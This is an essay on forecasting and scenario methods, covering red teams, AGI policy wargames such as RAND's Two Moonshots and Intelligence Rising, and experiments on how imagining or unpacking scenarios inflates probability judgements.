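Red teams and devil's advocates are assigned to criticize, so it matters whether assigned dissent works as well as sincere dissent. Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers compared the two in a 2001 experiment, using one sincere dissenter and three versions of a devil's advocate that differed in what the group knew about the advocate's own opinion. The sincere dissenter stimulated other people's thinking more than any of the three devil's advocates did, as measured by the quantity and quality of what people came up with.

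Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey (2002) looked instead at which information groups chose to read. They put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. In some groups, the members already agreed about a decision, and in others, one member preferred a different option. Some groups also used devil's advocacy. Groups tend to seek information that supports what they already favour, and real disagreement reduced this tendency more than devil's advocacy did. This suggests recruiting a red team from people who already doubt the plan, if any are available. Neither experiment tested whether the groups judged probabilities more accurately.

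Intelligence agencies teach their analysts red team analysis, devil's advocacy and other structured analytic techniques, which are meant to stop people settling too early on one explanation. One of the best known is the analysis of competing hypotheses. The analyst draws a grid with hypotheses along the top and evidence down the side, marks whether each piece of evidence fits each hypothesis, and favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it.

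David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami (2018) tested this technique on intelligence analysts, using a problem whose correct probabilities could be calculated. One group had recently learned the technique and used it, while another group from the same cohort used whatever approach they liked. The trained group was better at judging which information was useful, but the untrained group's probabilities were slightly more accurate and more consistent with one another. The researchers afterwards adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaged them across analysts, which reduced the mean error by 61%.

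A test of one technique on one artificial problem can't settle the value of the others, and the grid is a way to weigh hypotheses that somebody has already thought of. Still, the result suggests that a procedure can organise people's thinking without improving their probability estimates. The improvement came from a separate step that needed no new ideas about the case.

### Six runs of a Chinese moonshot

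In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, participants play the US president's advisers during a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Intelligence agencies first tell the group that the Chinese Communist Party has approved a $200 billion programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company says it has crossed a threshold that amounts to AGI and asks for direct government support. Participants discuss options from their staffs, with someone playing the national security adviser as chair, and recommend a course to the president.

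China launched its moonshot in all six runs because RAND had written it into the scenario. The runs show how participants responded to it. Participants found that they first had to judge whether the technical claims in the Chinese timetable and the American company's announcement were true, and they wanted the government to be able to do this quickly. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would mean cutting short the government's normal procedures. Those who worried more about the technology's safety were more willing to give up some of the US advantage in return for an understanding with China.

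The players' advice depended partly on estimates they held before the game. Somebody who puts the chance of a lasting first-mover advantage at 80% will recommend a different policy from somebody who puts it at 10%, even if they agree about everything else. The game identifies an estimate worth working on, much as robust decision making does when it finds the conditions that would change a plan, but it doesn't show who is right. It also showed that participants' views on how much time was left depended on what they took "AGI" to mean, so a forecaster would have to define the term before giving a number.

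### Intelligence Rising

In *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (2025), Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues describe Intelligence Rising, a game with a much wider range of endings. Teams play the American and Chinese governments and large technology companies such as Alphabet or Tencent. Each turn covers two years. Every team chooses up to two policy actions of almost any kind and decides how to spend its research effort, without knowing what the others have chosen. A facilitator then works out the results, often with dice. Research advances through set levels towards "radically transformative AI", meaning AI that changes society as deeply as farming or the steam engine did. CSER, the Cambridge research centre that helped develop the game, says on its *Intelligence Rising* page that the purpose is to let decision-makers test their assumptions.

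Three facilitators ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. Most had 8 to 12 players, drawn from AI companies, insurers, think tanks, universities and training courses. Five took place at conferences of the effective altruism community, many of whose members worry about AI risk. In at least 39 games, some of the players worked on AI development or governance or were training to. Most of the in-person games were in Britain, and some were in the United States.

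To draw out lessons, a fourth researcher had the facilitators separately write down answers to three questions, then led a session in which they sorted the answers into clusters. Theft of model weights or research secrets was among the most common events, and it often surprised players near the end. In quite a few games, the side losing the race attacked the leader to stop it from deploying its system. Players sometimes paused development earlier in the game, which often led to better outcomes. But no team with a transformative system ready delayed its release on safety grounds, although facilitators explicitly offered that choice in almost every game and many of these players had talked about AI safety throughout.

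The losing side's attack shows how a game can supply a scenario. Planners can add the attack to their list even if it happens only once, and the players' reasons help explain it. The players feared that a rival with transformative AI could end their country's independence, and the facilitators came to think that a treaty protecting each side's autonomy might remove that motive.

The evidence for these lessons is weaker than one might expect from 43 games. The facilitators wrote up only 17 of the games on the standard form, and much of what they reported about the others came from memory. They also designed the game, shared lessons with each other as they ran it, and co-wrote the article. The game has blind spots too. Its teams represented big firms, although start-ups were producing many of the most important systems, and players often resisted the idea that one company might become rich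 enough to control the future.

### Why forty-three games do not give a probability

In about a third of the more recent games of Intelligence Rising, China used force to seize the factories of Taiwan's main chipmaker, TSMC. That fraction is an estimate of how often the game produces this outcome, not of how likely a real invasion is. Playing more games would only make the estimate more precise. If a third of all 43 games had gone that way, the standard error would be about 7 percentage points, and 4,300 games would reduce it to 0.7.

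How often an outcome occurs in the games depends on choices the designers made before play began. They started from something like a race, and they made military, cyber and diplomatic power ways to win. Facilitators decided which actions could succeed and used dice for many of the rest. If the rules give a finished system a one-in-three chance of being safe, about a third of the systems players deploy will be safe, and that result is not evidence about real AI. To get a real probability from the games, someone would have to estimate how likely each set of starting conditions and rules is to match the world, which is the estimate the games were supposed to supply.

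Players also differ from the people they portray. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that Western players were less comfortable playing Chinese leaders, and that Americans had trouble switching from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other. Games also end, so a team that breaks a treaty in the final ten minutes does not have to live with the consequences as a real government would.

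Even a striking pattern across games may be weak evidence of how individual actors behave. In the few games where the teams agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly, the facilitator could secretly ask each team whether it would comply, and usually at least one cheated. This is weaker evidence against AI treaties than it may seem, because if each of four teams independently kept its word three times in four, at least one would cheat in 68% of games (1 − 0.75⁴).

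The game's designers deliberately made AI progress faster than their own median estimates so that players would take rapid change seriously. By 2024, the game's pace had turned out to be closer to events than those estimates were. This doesn't make the game a forecast, since the designers chose the pace for its effect on players. But it complicates any simple rule about trusting estimates over stories, because it shows that a scenario can be useful when its designers don't restrict it to what they think is likely.

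RAND analysts have long been wary of using games to make predictions. Brewer (1974), in *Gaming*, considered the use of games in forecasting and listed methods of validation among the problems that still needed research. Schwabe (1994), in *An Introduction to Analytic Gaming*, wrote that a good game produces "increased understanding" and that gaming is not a method for finding solutions.

### RAND's proposals for joining the methods

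Two RAND papers from spring 2026 propose to bring forecasting into this work. The first, summarised in Society Speaks' *Integrating Forecasting with Gaming* (2026), argues that combining forecasts with games can improve decisions, learning and strategic assessment in US defence organisations. The second, *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026), recommends that intelligence analysts add probabilistic reasoning, explicit measures of uncertainty and carefully designed questions to techniques they already use, such as red team analysis and scenario planning. It presents forecasting as a supporting discipline that would leave those techniques in place. A related project by RAND and Metaculus, *Integrated Strategic Forecasting* (Agachi, Jørgensen and Hickman), combines scenario planning with crowd forecasts.

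The safety office might combine these methods by starting with a red team, which thinks of the foreign subsidiary. An analyst turns the idea into a defined event, such as a company moving a large training run abroad within a year of the first inspection. Forecasters estimate its probability, and if it is high enough to matter, the office runs a game to explore how other governments might respond. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* recommends a similar sequence for defence research, in which an office might use a game to identify promising technologies and then build models of the best ones. The safety office's sequence separates scenario generation from probability estimation by stage, and also by person if the forecasters never sit on the red team.

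The proposal is sensible, but its main benefit is still unproven. Nobody knows whether forecasters who have read an account of a game give more accurate probabilities than those who have only the defined events and the evidence. It is also uncertain how probability estimates affect players. Players who hear that an attack has a 3% chance may never try one, and the game would then lose the surprises that justified running it.

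An experiment could settle the first question. Organisers would take a few dozen near-term events from red teams and games, give the full accounts to a random half of the forecasters, and compare Brier scores after the events resolved. This would need a large pool of forecasters, and RAND no longer runs its own. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, which grew out of CSET's Foretell and collected forecasts from several thousand people, is now only an archive.

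## What imagining one future does to its judged probability

Writing or reading a scenario means imagining one course of events in detail. Since the 1970s, psychologists have run experiments on how this affects probability judgements. In most of them, people who imagined an event then thought it more likely, despite having no new evidence.

### Carter, Ford and an inflamed liver

In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 undergraduates before the 1976 American presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought him more likely to win than those who imagined a Ford victory did. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that was a recent champion. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the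 team would play in a major bowl game, but the two groups predicted similar season records. The effect was inconsistent, since anyone who had come to think better of the team should have changed both predictions.

Later experimenters found the same effect with events in people's own lives. In 1982 Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter asked people to imagine winning a contest or being arrested, and each group came to believe more strongly that the event could happen to them. Homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe than those who had received an information packet about it. The subscriptions are weaker evidence that imagining an event raises its judged probability, because imagining the pleasure of cable television also gives people a reason to buy it.

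In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985) asked participants to imagine catching a disease. Imagining it made the disease seem more likely when the symptoms were familiar, such as headaches, but less likely when they were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. If the same is true of AI futures, people who imagine both scenarios would overrate a theft by spies relative to a slow loss of human influence in thousands of offices, which few people could picture.

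Planners also go over the same story many times. *Get Real* (Szpunar and Schacter, 2013) tested the effect of repetition on 30 students, who each imagined 90 pleasant, unpleasant or neutral encounters involving people, places and objects they knew. The next day they imagined half of the encounters three more times, then went through all 90 once more and rated how plausible each was from 1 to 5. Repetition raised the average rating from 2.27 to 2.77 for unpleasant encounters (d = 0.89) and from 2.47 to 2.81 for pleasant ones (d = 0.72). The average for neutral encounters rose only from 2.66 to 2.79, which could have been chance.

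Szpunar and Schacter asked about plausibility because they expected most ratings of likelihood to be close to zero. Plausibility was also the only thing Shell's planners required of a scenario. If a team spends a month on a frightening scenario and reports that it now seems quite plausible, that judgment may partly reflect how often they have gone over it.

### A cause added to an outcome

Adding one clause, about a Russian invasion of Poland, more than tripled the average probability that Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters in Istanbul gave to a diplomatic break, even though they did not have to imagine anything at length. The ratio is large, but the forecasters chose from nine fixed answers, including 0.1% and 0.5%, so the averages differ by about one step on the scale.

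A few months earlier, Tversky and Kahneman had put similar pairs of questions to 245 students. Half estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America in 1983 that would drown more than 1,000 people. The others estimated the chance of an earthquake in California causing such a flood. The average estimate was higher for the earthquake version, 3.1% against 2.2%, even though it leaves out every flood with another cause.

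In another problem, people ranked statements about a Mr P. by how likely they were. The statement that he had killed an employee was ranked above the statement that he was a drug addict by 23% of people, rising to 50% when the killing was said to be to stop the employee talking to the police. Tversky and Kahneman found that adding a motive tends to make an act seem more likely when the motive explains the act reasonably well, seems fairly likely in itself, and would not have come to mind unprompted, which are also qualities that a scenario writer looks for in a cause.

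Critics have argued that the wording of such questions produces the errors, perhaps because people misread "A and B" as "B, given A". Tversky and Kahneman tested this with an imaginary health survey. They asked 147 students what percentage of the men surveyed had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The second figure cannot exceed the first, yet 65% of the students made it higher. Those students gave an average of 45% for the combination. Another group, asked what percentage of the men over 55 had had a heart attack, gave an average of 59%. Since the averages differ, misreading cannot explain the whole error, though it may explain some.

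Gigerenzer (1991) made the more basic objection that the laws of probability apply to frequencies and need not apply to beliefs about a single case. If so, the Istanbul forecasters broke no rule, but nobody could give a probability to a theft of model weights in 2028 either. The objection doesn't explain the health survey, where most students erred even though the question was about shares of a definite group of men. But the survey also gives Gigerenzer some support, because only 25% of students made the error when asked how many of 100 men fell into each group instead of what percentage. The figure fell to 11% when students also had to say how many of the 100 were over 55.

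In *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, a history of their heated 1996 exchange, Collins quotes Michael Lewis's account that Kahneman and Tversky felt Gigerenzer had ignored their strongest evidence. For a planner, the important difference is between seeing the parts of a story side by side and seeing only the whole. Counting men helps because it shows the smaller group inside the larger one. Each forecaster in Istanbul saw one version of the question and had nothing to compare it with, and the reader of a finished scenario is usually in the same position. An estimator who first gives a probability for the theft, and then one for new government powers if the theft happens, at least has the parts in front of her when she judges the combination.

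### Why it happens, and what would prevent it

Carroll attributed the effect to the availability heuristic, in which people judge how likely an event is partly by how easily it comes to mind. Something they have just imagined comes to mind easily. Carroll also told some students to explain the outcome they were imagining, and their predictions were no different from those of students who only imagined it, which suggests that explaining the outcome added nothing. Sherman's hard-to-picture symptoms fit this account well, but Szpunar and Schacter's results fit it less well. Plausibility ratings tended to rise most among students for whom imagining had become easier (r = 0.42), but the correlation with emotional arousal was higher (r = 0.59). With only 30 students, the difference between the two correlations may be due to chance.

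If imagining a future makes it seem more likely because it becomes easier to recall, planners need to keep the scenarios from the people who estimate the probabilities. They also risk underestimating the futures they never wrote up, since those remain hard to picture.

Another explanation is causal coherence, meaning that a future seems likely when each event gives a reason for the next, whether or not anyone can picture it. The questions about Mr P.'s motive and the Californian earthquake both support this explanation, since neither was very vivid. If this explanation is right, cutting August and the spies from the story of the stolen weights would remove the vividness, but the story would still mislead because it would still say that the theft led to government controls. Estimators would need to receive the events as separate questions that don't state a causal link between them.

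Koehler proposed a third explanation in a 1991 review, *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*. To imagine or explain an outcome, people temporarily assume that it is true and ask how well it accounts for what they know. While they do this, they frame the problem around that outcome, interpret the evidence in light of it and look for information that bears on it, so they give the alternatives less consideration. Koehler concludes that any task in which people treat a hypothesis as true is enough to raise their confidence in it, and a premortem is such a task.

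If Koehler is right, a person's probability estimate depends more on the task she has been doing than on the words she has read. The scenario's author is badly placed to judge it, because nobody can write a scenario without supposing that it happens. A colleague who reads the whole text while looking for other outcomes might avoid this effect, until someone asks her to explain how the scenario could come true. A week's break between writing and estimating probably wouldn't help the author much, because although a vivid picture may fade in that time, an author who has stopped looking for alternatives won't necessarily start again.

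Sherman's results are hard for this account to explain, because the people who imagined the obscure symptoms also supposed that they had caught the disease, yet they came to think it less likely. But more than one explanation could be correct, and a good scenario is vivid, coherent and temporarily assumed to be true at the same time. Few experiments have separated the explanations in the way a planner would need.

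### Authors who ignored their own bad news

Imagining an outcome doesn't always make people expect it. *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios* (Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues, 2000) reports five experiments on when people expect to finish a task. In the first, 78 students each wrote a best-case, worst-case or realistic account of how they would complete a piece of coursework. Students who wrote a worst case said that, if it came true, they would finish on average 0.7 days after the deadline, but they expected to finish 1.4 days before it. The best-case group expected to finish 1.5 days before it. On average, the students finished almost exactly at the deadline.

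In another experiment, students wrote three accounts of how they would finish. The dates in the third account, the most pessimistic, were about right on average: they fell 0.9 days before the deadline, and the students actually finished 1.0 days before it. But their final predictions followed the first account and averaged 1.8 days before the deadline.

The last two experiments compared authors with readers. Ninety-eight students each wrote a story about sending in their tax return, either four weeks early or on the last day. Newby-Clark and colleagues told half of each group to make the story plausible and half to make it implausible. The students then predicted when they would actually send their return. Next, 98 other students each read one of the stories and its author's instructions, and predicted when that author would send the return. The averages, in days before the deadline, were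 as follows.

| Story | Author's prediction | Reader's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Early, plausible | 19.5 | 24.3 |
| Early, implausible | 11.9 | 18.8 |
| Last day, plausible | 14.0 | 3.5 |
| Last day, implausible | 15.8 | 9.3 |

The people who wrote the stories paid some attention to plausibility when the story was optimistic and none when it was pessimistic. The readers' predictions followed the story in both cases. Overall, the two groups predicted 21.6 days after an optimistic story and 6.4 days after a pessimistic one, although they knew that the experimenters had decided how the story would end.

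Newby-Clark and colleagues think the participants who wrote the scenarios disregarded bad news because they wanted to finish early and believed they could deal with any obstacle. Carroll's students had no control over the election, which may be why imagining it affected their judgments. But the scenario writers also knew far more about their own habits than the readers did, so motive may not fully explain the difference. All five of Newby-Clark's experiments measured dates rather than probabilities.

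The results still complicate the case for having one person write a scenario and another estimate its probability. An AI company's safety team that writes a scenario in which its own safeguards fail may keep trusting those safeguards, much as the students kept trusting their timetables. Outsiders who read the same scenario may believe it too readily, so giving them the estimate could replace an underestimate of the risk with an overestimate.

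### When the story deserves to be believed

An estimator is sometimes right to raise a probability after reading a scenario. Tešić and Hahn note that research has consistently found that an explanation for an event increases people's confidence in it, and often it should. In the stolen-weights example, which uses invented figures, an estimator who had overlooked theft as a route to government control of training runs should move from 12% to 15% after reading the scenario, because it has given her a real argument. She should not move to 40%, which is the probability if the theft has already happened.

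In Carroll's election experiment, the experimenter decided which students would imagine Carter winning and which would imagine Ford winning, so the assignment was not evidence about the election. Imagining a Carter win may have reminded some students of his real strengths. But a student who knows she has considered only one side should allow for what she would have found on the other. If both groups had done this, they would have given similar answers.

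The tax returns are a cleaner case, because the outcomes are known. Among the authors whom the researchers could reach afterwards, those who had written optimistic stories sent their returns an average of 10.9 days before the deadline, and those who had written pessimistic ones sent them 13.4 days before. That small difference could be chance, and it is the opposite of what the stories suggested. For the same authors, readers had predicted 20.4 days after reading the optimistic stories and 6.1 days after reading the pessimistic ones. The stories were written to order and contained almost no information about when their authors would finish, but they still shifted readers' predictions by about two weeks.

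Most AI scenarios lie between these cases. Their writers choose the endings but often know things that readers don't. One way to separate the effect of the argument from the effect of the story would be to give some estimators only the argument, such as "a theft of model weights would give the government a reason to take control of training". If their estimates rise as much as those of people who read the full scenario, the argument explains the rise. If only the full-scenario readers raise their estimates, they should be able to name something else they learned from it. If they can't, the rise is probably bias.

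### Experiments with stories about AI

There are very few direct tests with AI narratives. The closest is a small study on the forum LessWrong, *conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, in which 42 people estimated the probabilities of four cooperative actions between the United States and China. About half of them first had to imagine being the US president and learning of a Chinese breakthrough in AI. Imagining this crisis may have raised their estimates of cooperation, but with some 20 people in each group, the result is only weak evidence. It is also odd, because cooperation was a possible response to the crisis they imagined, not part of it.

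*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) also reports probability estimates. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and argues that advanced AI would kill everyone, spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin then put counterarguments to him, and the audience asked questions. Before and after the event, 89 people chose a range for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe if companies went largely unimpeded. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimate and none lowered it, while two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it.

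Newcomers would move most whether the event gave them good arguments, of which they had heard the fewest, or simply a striking picture for the first time. Before the event, people who knew the arguments well did not give noticeably higher estimates than people who barely knew them. One might expect a gap if such talks raised estimates permanently, although an audience that chose to attend is a poor sample for testing this. The study had no control group, and Soares was both the speaker and an author.

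In the largest experiments, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) recruited 10,800 people in the United States and Britain for three studies. Some saw five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, others saw headlines about present harms or benefits, and a control group saw none. The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale in the third study, the rise was 0.31, which was not significant after correction for the number of tests. Participants rated how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" the harm, so their answers mixed what AI could do with what it will do. A separate question covered likelihood within ten years, but the results Hoes and Gilardi discuss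 for it concern immediate harms, on which the existential headlines had no consistent effect.

Specialists may be harder to sway. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, randomly assigned AI experts to read one of four texts. These included a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner and an ordinary news article that did not mention existential risk. Before and after reading, the experts rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". No text had a significant effect. One participant dismissed the reading as "the usual dramatic narrativization of events". But only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 per text. A simple comparison between two groups of that size would reliably detect only a very large effect, of about 0.85 standard deviations or more.

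Public opinion can also be hard to change. In a March 2024 survey described in UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, participants read that experts expected AI to threaten jobs by 2026, 2030 or 2060. Those who read 2026 or 2030 were not significantly more alarmed than those who read 2060.

*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model helps people write about their own lives under some future event. It was tested on cuts to science funding with 1,007 people and on a cyberattack against satellites with 894. Writing their own story made people feel that the issue was closer to their lives than reading an expert's story on the same topic did, by 0.36 standard deviations in the funding study and 0.38 in the satellite study. Neither topic was a risk from AI, and participants were not asked how likely the events were.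 If ease of recall works as Carroll thought, their probability estimates should have risen too, but their comments give some reason to doubt this. In the satellite study, 29 of the 78 substantive complaints were that the story was implausible, and one writer found it "a bit too doomsday to be believable".

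## What working through several futures does to probabilities

Imagining a single future can make it seem too likely. Working through several, as scenario planners do, sometimes corrects this, but it can also make every one of them seem more likely, until the probabilities people assign add up to well over 100%. People who are given a short list of futures also tend to assign too little probability to whatever the list omits.

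### Support theory

In *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of the same event can get different numbers. Each description has some degree of support, written s, which is how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

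Tversky and Koehler assume that the same event can have different support depending on how it is described. When someone unpacks a broad description, replacing it with a list of specific ways it could come true, the parts together usually have more support than the whole had. In symbols, if A₁ and A₂ together cover the same cases as A, then s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂).

The earlier question was whether US officials will gain the power to halt a private company's training run before 2029. An estimator might read only "officials gain the power", or she might read a list of routes: after a theft of model weights, after an accident, through a bill already before Congress, or in some other way. The opposite outcome can also be described in one phrase or as a list (Congress deadlocks, the White House objects, the companies accept voluntary limits, or something else gets in the way). With invented values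 for support, the formula gives a different answer for each of the four combinations of descriptions.

| What the estimator reads | Support for the power | Support for no power | Judged probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One phrase for each side | 2 | 8 | 20% |
| Four routes to the power | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| Four reasons for no power | 2 | 12 | 14% |
| Both lists | 4 | 12 | 25% |

The evidence is the same in every row, and so is the event.

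When she judges each route separately, the probabilities add up to more than she gave the whole. Suppose "after a theft" has support 1, and "no power, or power by another route" has support 9. The formula then gives the theft route a probability of 10%. Four such routes add up to 40%, twice the 20% she gave the whole. This is called subadditivity, where the judgment for the whole is less than the sum of the judgments for its parts.

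With only two outcomes, P(A, B) and P(B, A) share a denominator and must add up to 1. The theory therefore predicts that probabilities will total 1 for yes/no questions and more than 1 for questions with three or more answers.

### A retired farmer's heart attack

Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) tested both predictions in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*. Fifty-two expert physicians in Tel Aviv read about a 67-year-old retired farmer admitted to hospital with a heart attack, and each estimated the probability of one of four outcomes. The averages were 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for leaving hospital but dying within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living longer than that. Exactly one of these outcomes must occur, but the averages add up to 164%. In Toronto, 149 medical students read about the same patient. Half estimated the chance that he would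 survive his hospital stay, and half estimated the chance that he would die during it. Their averages were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%.

Unpacking can justifiably raise a probability by reminding people of something they had overlooked. That can't explain the estimates for the farmer, because no physician had forgotten that a patient might live for five years. Naming the outcome raised the estimates just by drawing attention to it. The answers were inaccurate as well as inconsistent, since every group's average was higher than the frequency in the medical literature.

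The effect seems to occur even when people have no reason to take a question about an outcome as a hint that the outcome is likely. The physicians knew that colleagues were judging the other three outcomes, and Redelmeier and colleagues point out that the effect persists even when people know that the outcome they are judging was chosen at random. In one such test, people estimated the percentage of couples with a given number of children. The estimates for none, one, two and three added up to 145%, without including larger families. According to *Support Theory*, the effect is weaker when people estimate frequencies instead of probabilities. This fits the health survey, where counting men out of 100 reduced the conjunction error.

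Unpacking can affect planners' decisions even when they don't give numbers. Another 148 Toronto students read about a woman with a fever and a headache, and decided whether to order a scan of her head. For one group, the case ended with a sentence saying that many diagnoses were possible, including sinusitis. For the other group, the same sentence listed sinusitis and four more serious conditions. In the first group 20% chose the scan, compared with 32% in the second, although none of the students had estimated a probability.

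### The missile crisis and the break-up of Canada

Experts on world politics make the same mistake. In 2001 Philip Tetlock and the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow published studies on how such experts reason about history. The first concerned near misses, such as claims that a small accident could have started open war between the Cold War powers. Experts who trusted general laws of politics tended to dismiss these stories, especially if they had a high need for closure (a strong preference for firm answers).

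In the second experiment, 64 experts estimated how likely peaceful and more violent endings to the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had been at various points in the crisis. A control group judged the violent endings as a single class. The others unpacked them into six subsets, according to whether the fighting stayed in the Caribbean, how many people it killed and whether anyone used nuclear weapons. The crisis had to end one way or the other, so the probabilities should have added up to 1. They added up to 1.12 in the control group, a little more than support theory predicts for a two-way question, and to 1.38 among experts with a low need for closure who unpacked the violent endings.

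The people making these judgments knew that the crisis had ended peacefully. People who know how an event ended tend to see that ending as inevitable, so raising the probabilities of violent endings somewhat might even have been a useful correction. Nobody could score the answers for accuracy, because nobody knows how close the crisis came to war.

Tetlock also ran scenario exercises, which he describes in his 2005 book on expert forecasting. He divided his experts into "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, and "foxes", who draw on many small ones and change their minds more readily. Foxes were usually the better forecasters. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, describes an exercise on the possible breakup of Canada, held around the time of a referendum on Quebec's independence. When asked simply whether Canada would break up, the experts gave probabilities that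 added up to 1.0. They then gave probabilities to many branches, which combined separatist election wins, referendum results, economic downturns and degrees of acrimony. The average total rose to 1.58, and the foxes' average to 2.09.

In a 2006 review of the book for Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan adds that the exercises, which also covered the Japanese economy, raised the experts' probabilities for events that did not happen. Foxes who specialised in the topic were affected most. Tetlock attributes this to the scenarios' vivid images and plausible plots, which make it "increasingly taxing" to keep the other possibilities in view.

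Open-minded experts, or foxes, did worst, which may seem odd given that they responded better to evidence elsewhere in the project. Collins reports that after a surprising result, foxes revised their estimates by about 59% of the amount probability theory required, and hedgehogs by only 19%. Readiness to revise is useful when there is new evidence, but a scenario exercise supplies only stories. Foxes can usually find some merit in a story and so revise their estimates, while hedgehogs dismiss it and keep their original numbers.

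The loss of accuracy is weaker evidence than the totals, because accuracy depends on how events turned out, while a total of 158% is wrong whatever happens. Canada held together, so any exercise that raised the probability of a break-up was bound to score badly. But the separatists lost the October 1995 referendum by only about one percentage point, and if they had won, the same inflated numbers might have looked accurate.

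Tetlock's team later tested training as a remedy in a forecasting tournament funded by IARPA. One module taught volunteers to generate new futures and use decision trees, and warned them against assigning probabilities that add up to more than 1. Another taught them to look for similar past cases and to average estimates from different sources. Volunteers who took the second module made better forecasts than those who took the first.

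### Branches that nobody misses

Engineers use fault trees to organise the ways a system can fail. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) found that people were "quite insensitive" to what was missing from a tree. One tree listed reasons a car might fail to start. People who saw the full tree put about 8% of failures under "all other problems". Another group saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism, so "all other problems" now had to cover those failures too. Going by the first group's answers, the second group should have put about 47% there. They put 14% there and spread the rest over the branches they could see. Experienced mechanics made much the same mistake.

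When Fischhoff and colleagues presented one branch as two, people judged it more important, as support theory would later predict. Adding detail alone made little difference, which suggests that a scenario's length may not by itself distort estimates much.

A scenario set works like a fault tree, and readers are unlikely to notice a missing branch. The European bank's directors did not foresee the sub-prime collapse, even though they had a wall full of clusters and arrows in front of them. A residual outcome is meant to cover such gaps, but people give it too little probability. Redelmeier and colleagues asked 59 hospital doctors at Stanford about a 22-year-old woman with abdominal pain. Half of them divided 100% among gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" 50%. The others saw a list with three more diagnoses, including appendicitis, and gave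 those three and "none of the above" a combined 69%. The two figures should have been equal, because both cover every illness except gastroenteritis and ectopic pregnancy.

The doctors' estimates for gastroenteritis suggest another reason why the list of options affects the probabilities people give. The doctors gave it 31% when it was one of three options and 16% when it was one of six, close to the equal shares of 33% and 17%. In 2005 Craig Fox and Robert Clemen proposed that people often start by dividing the probability equally among the options they see, then adjust too little for what they know. They called the result partition dependence. In five studies they found that it was weaker when people knew more about the subject, but that leading experts in decision analysis were still prone to it.

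As a simple model, suppose an estimator believes that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10%, but her answers move a third of the way from her belief towards equal shares for each option on the form. If the form offers "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", she writes (2/3 × 10%) + (1/3 × 50%), or about 23%, for catastrophe. If it offers catastrophe and four kinds of good outcome, she writes about 13%. If it offers three kinds of catastrophe and one good outcome, her answers for the three catastrophes add up to about 32%. Her estimate varies by almost 20 points solely because of how the form divides the outcomes. The same effect could occur when a panel divides 100% among three AI scenarios.

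### Explaining more than one outcome

There is also good evidence in favour of working through several futures, from experiments in which people explain how an outcome might come about. Explaining one outcome makes it seem more likely, and explaining a second usually reduces this bias. *Sequential and simultaneous multiple explanation* (Litchfield and Fan, 2007) describes a 1982 study by Craig Anderson in which people saw invented data on firefighters and explained why a taste for risk might make someone better, or worse, at the job. Anderson then told them the data were fictional. People who had explained only one relationship still believed in it. Those who had also explained the opposite relationship believed in the first one less, though they still leaned towards it.

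Explaining the opposite might work because people split the difference between their two explanations, or because they feel confused and retreat to the middle of the scale. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, tested these possibilities with questions that had more than two answers. For example, if a pupil's marks could rise, fall or stay the same, people who split the difference should be more hopeful after explaining a rise and then no change than after explaining a fall and then no change. People who are confused should have little confidence in their answers.

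In two experiments, explaining two outcomes reduced the bias even when the second was not the opposite of the first. People went on to consider other outcomes they hadn't been asked to explain. In a third experiment, how well the method worked depended on how plausible people found the second outcome. A far-fetched "wild card" may therefore do little to reduce a planner's confidence in a favourite scenario. The second scenario also needn't be the opposite of the first, as it often is in a two-by-two grid.

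The form of the answer probably helps explain why considering several futures helped these people but misled Tetlock's foxes. In experiments of this kind, people often answer on a single scale that runs from one outcome to its opposite, so a second explanation can only pull them back from the first, which can correct their estimate. Tetlock's experts gave each branch its own number, so all the numbers could rise together and inflate the total.

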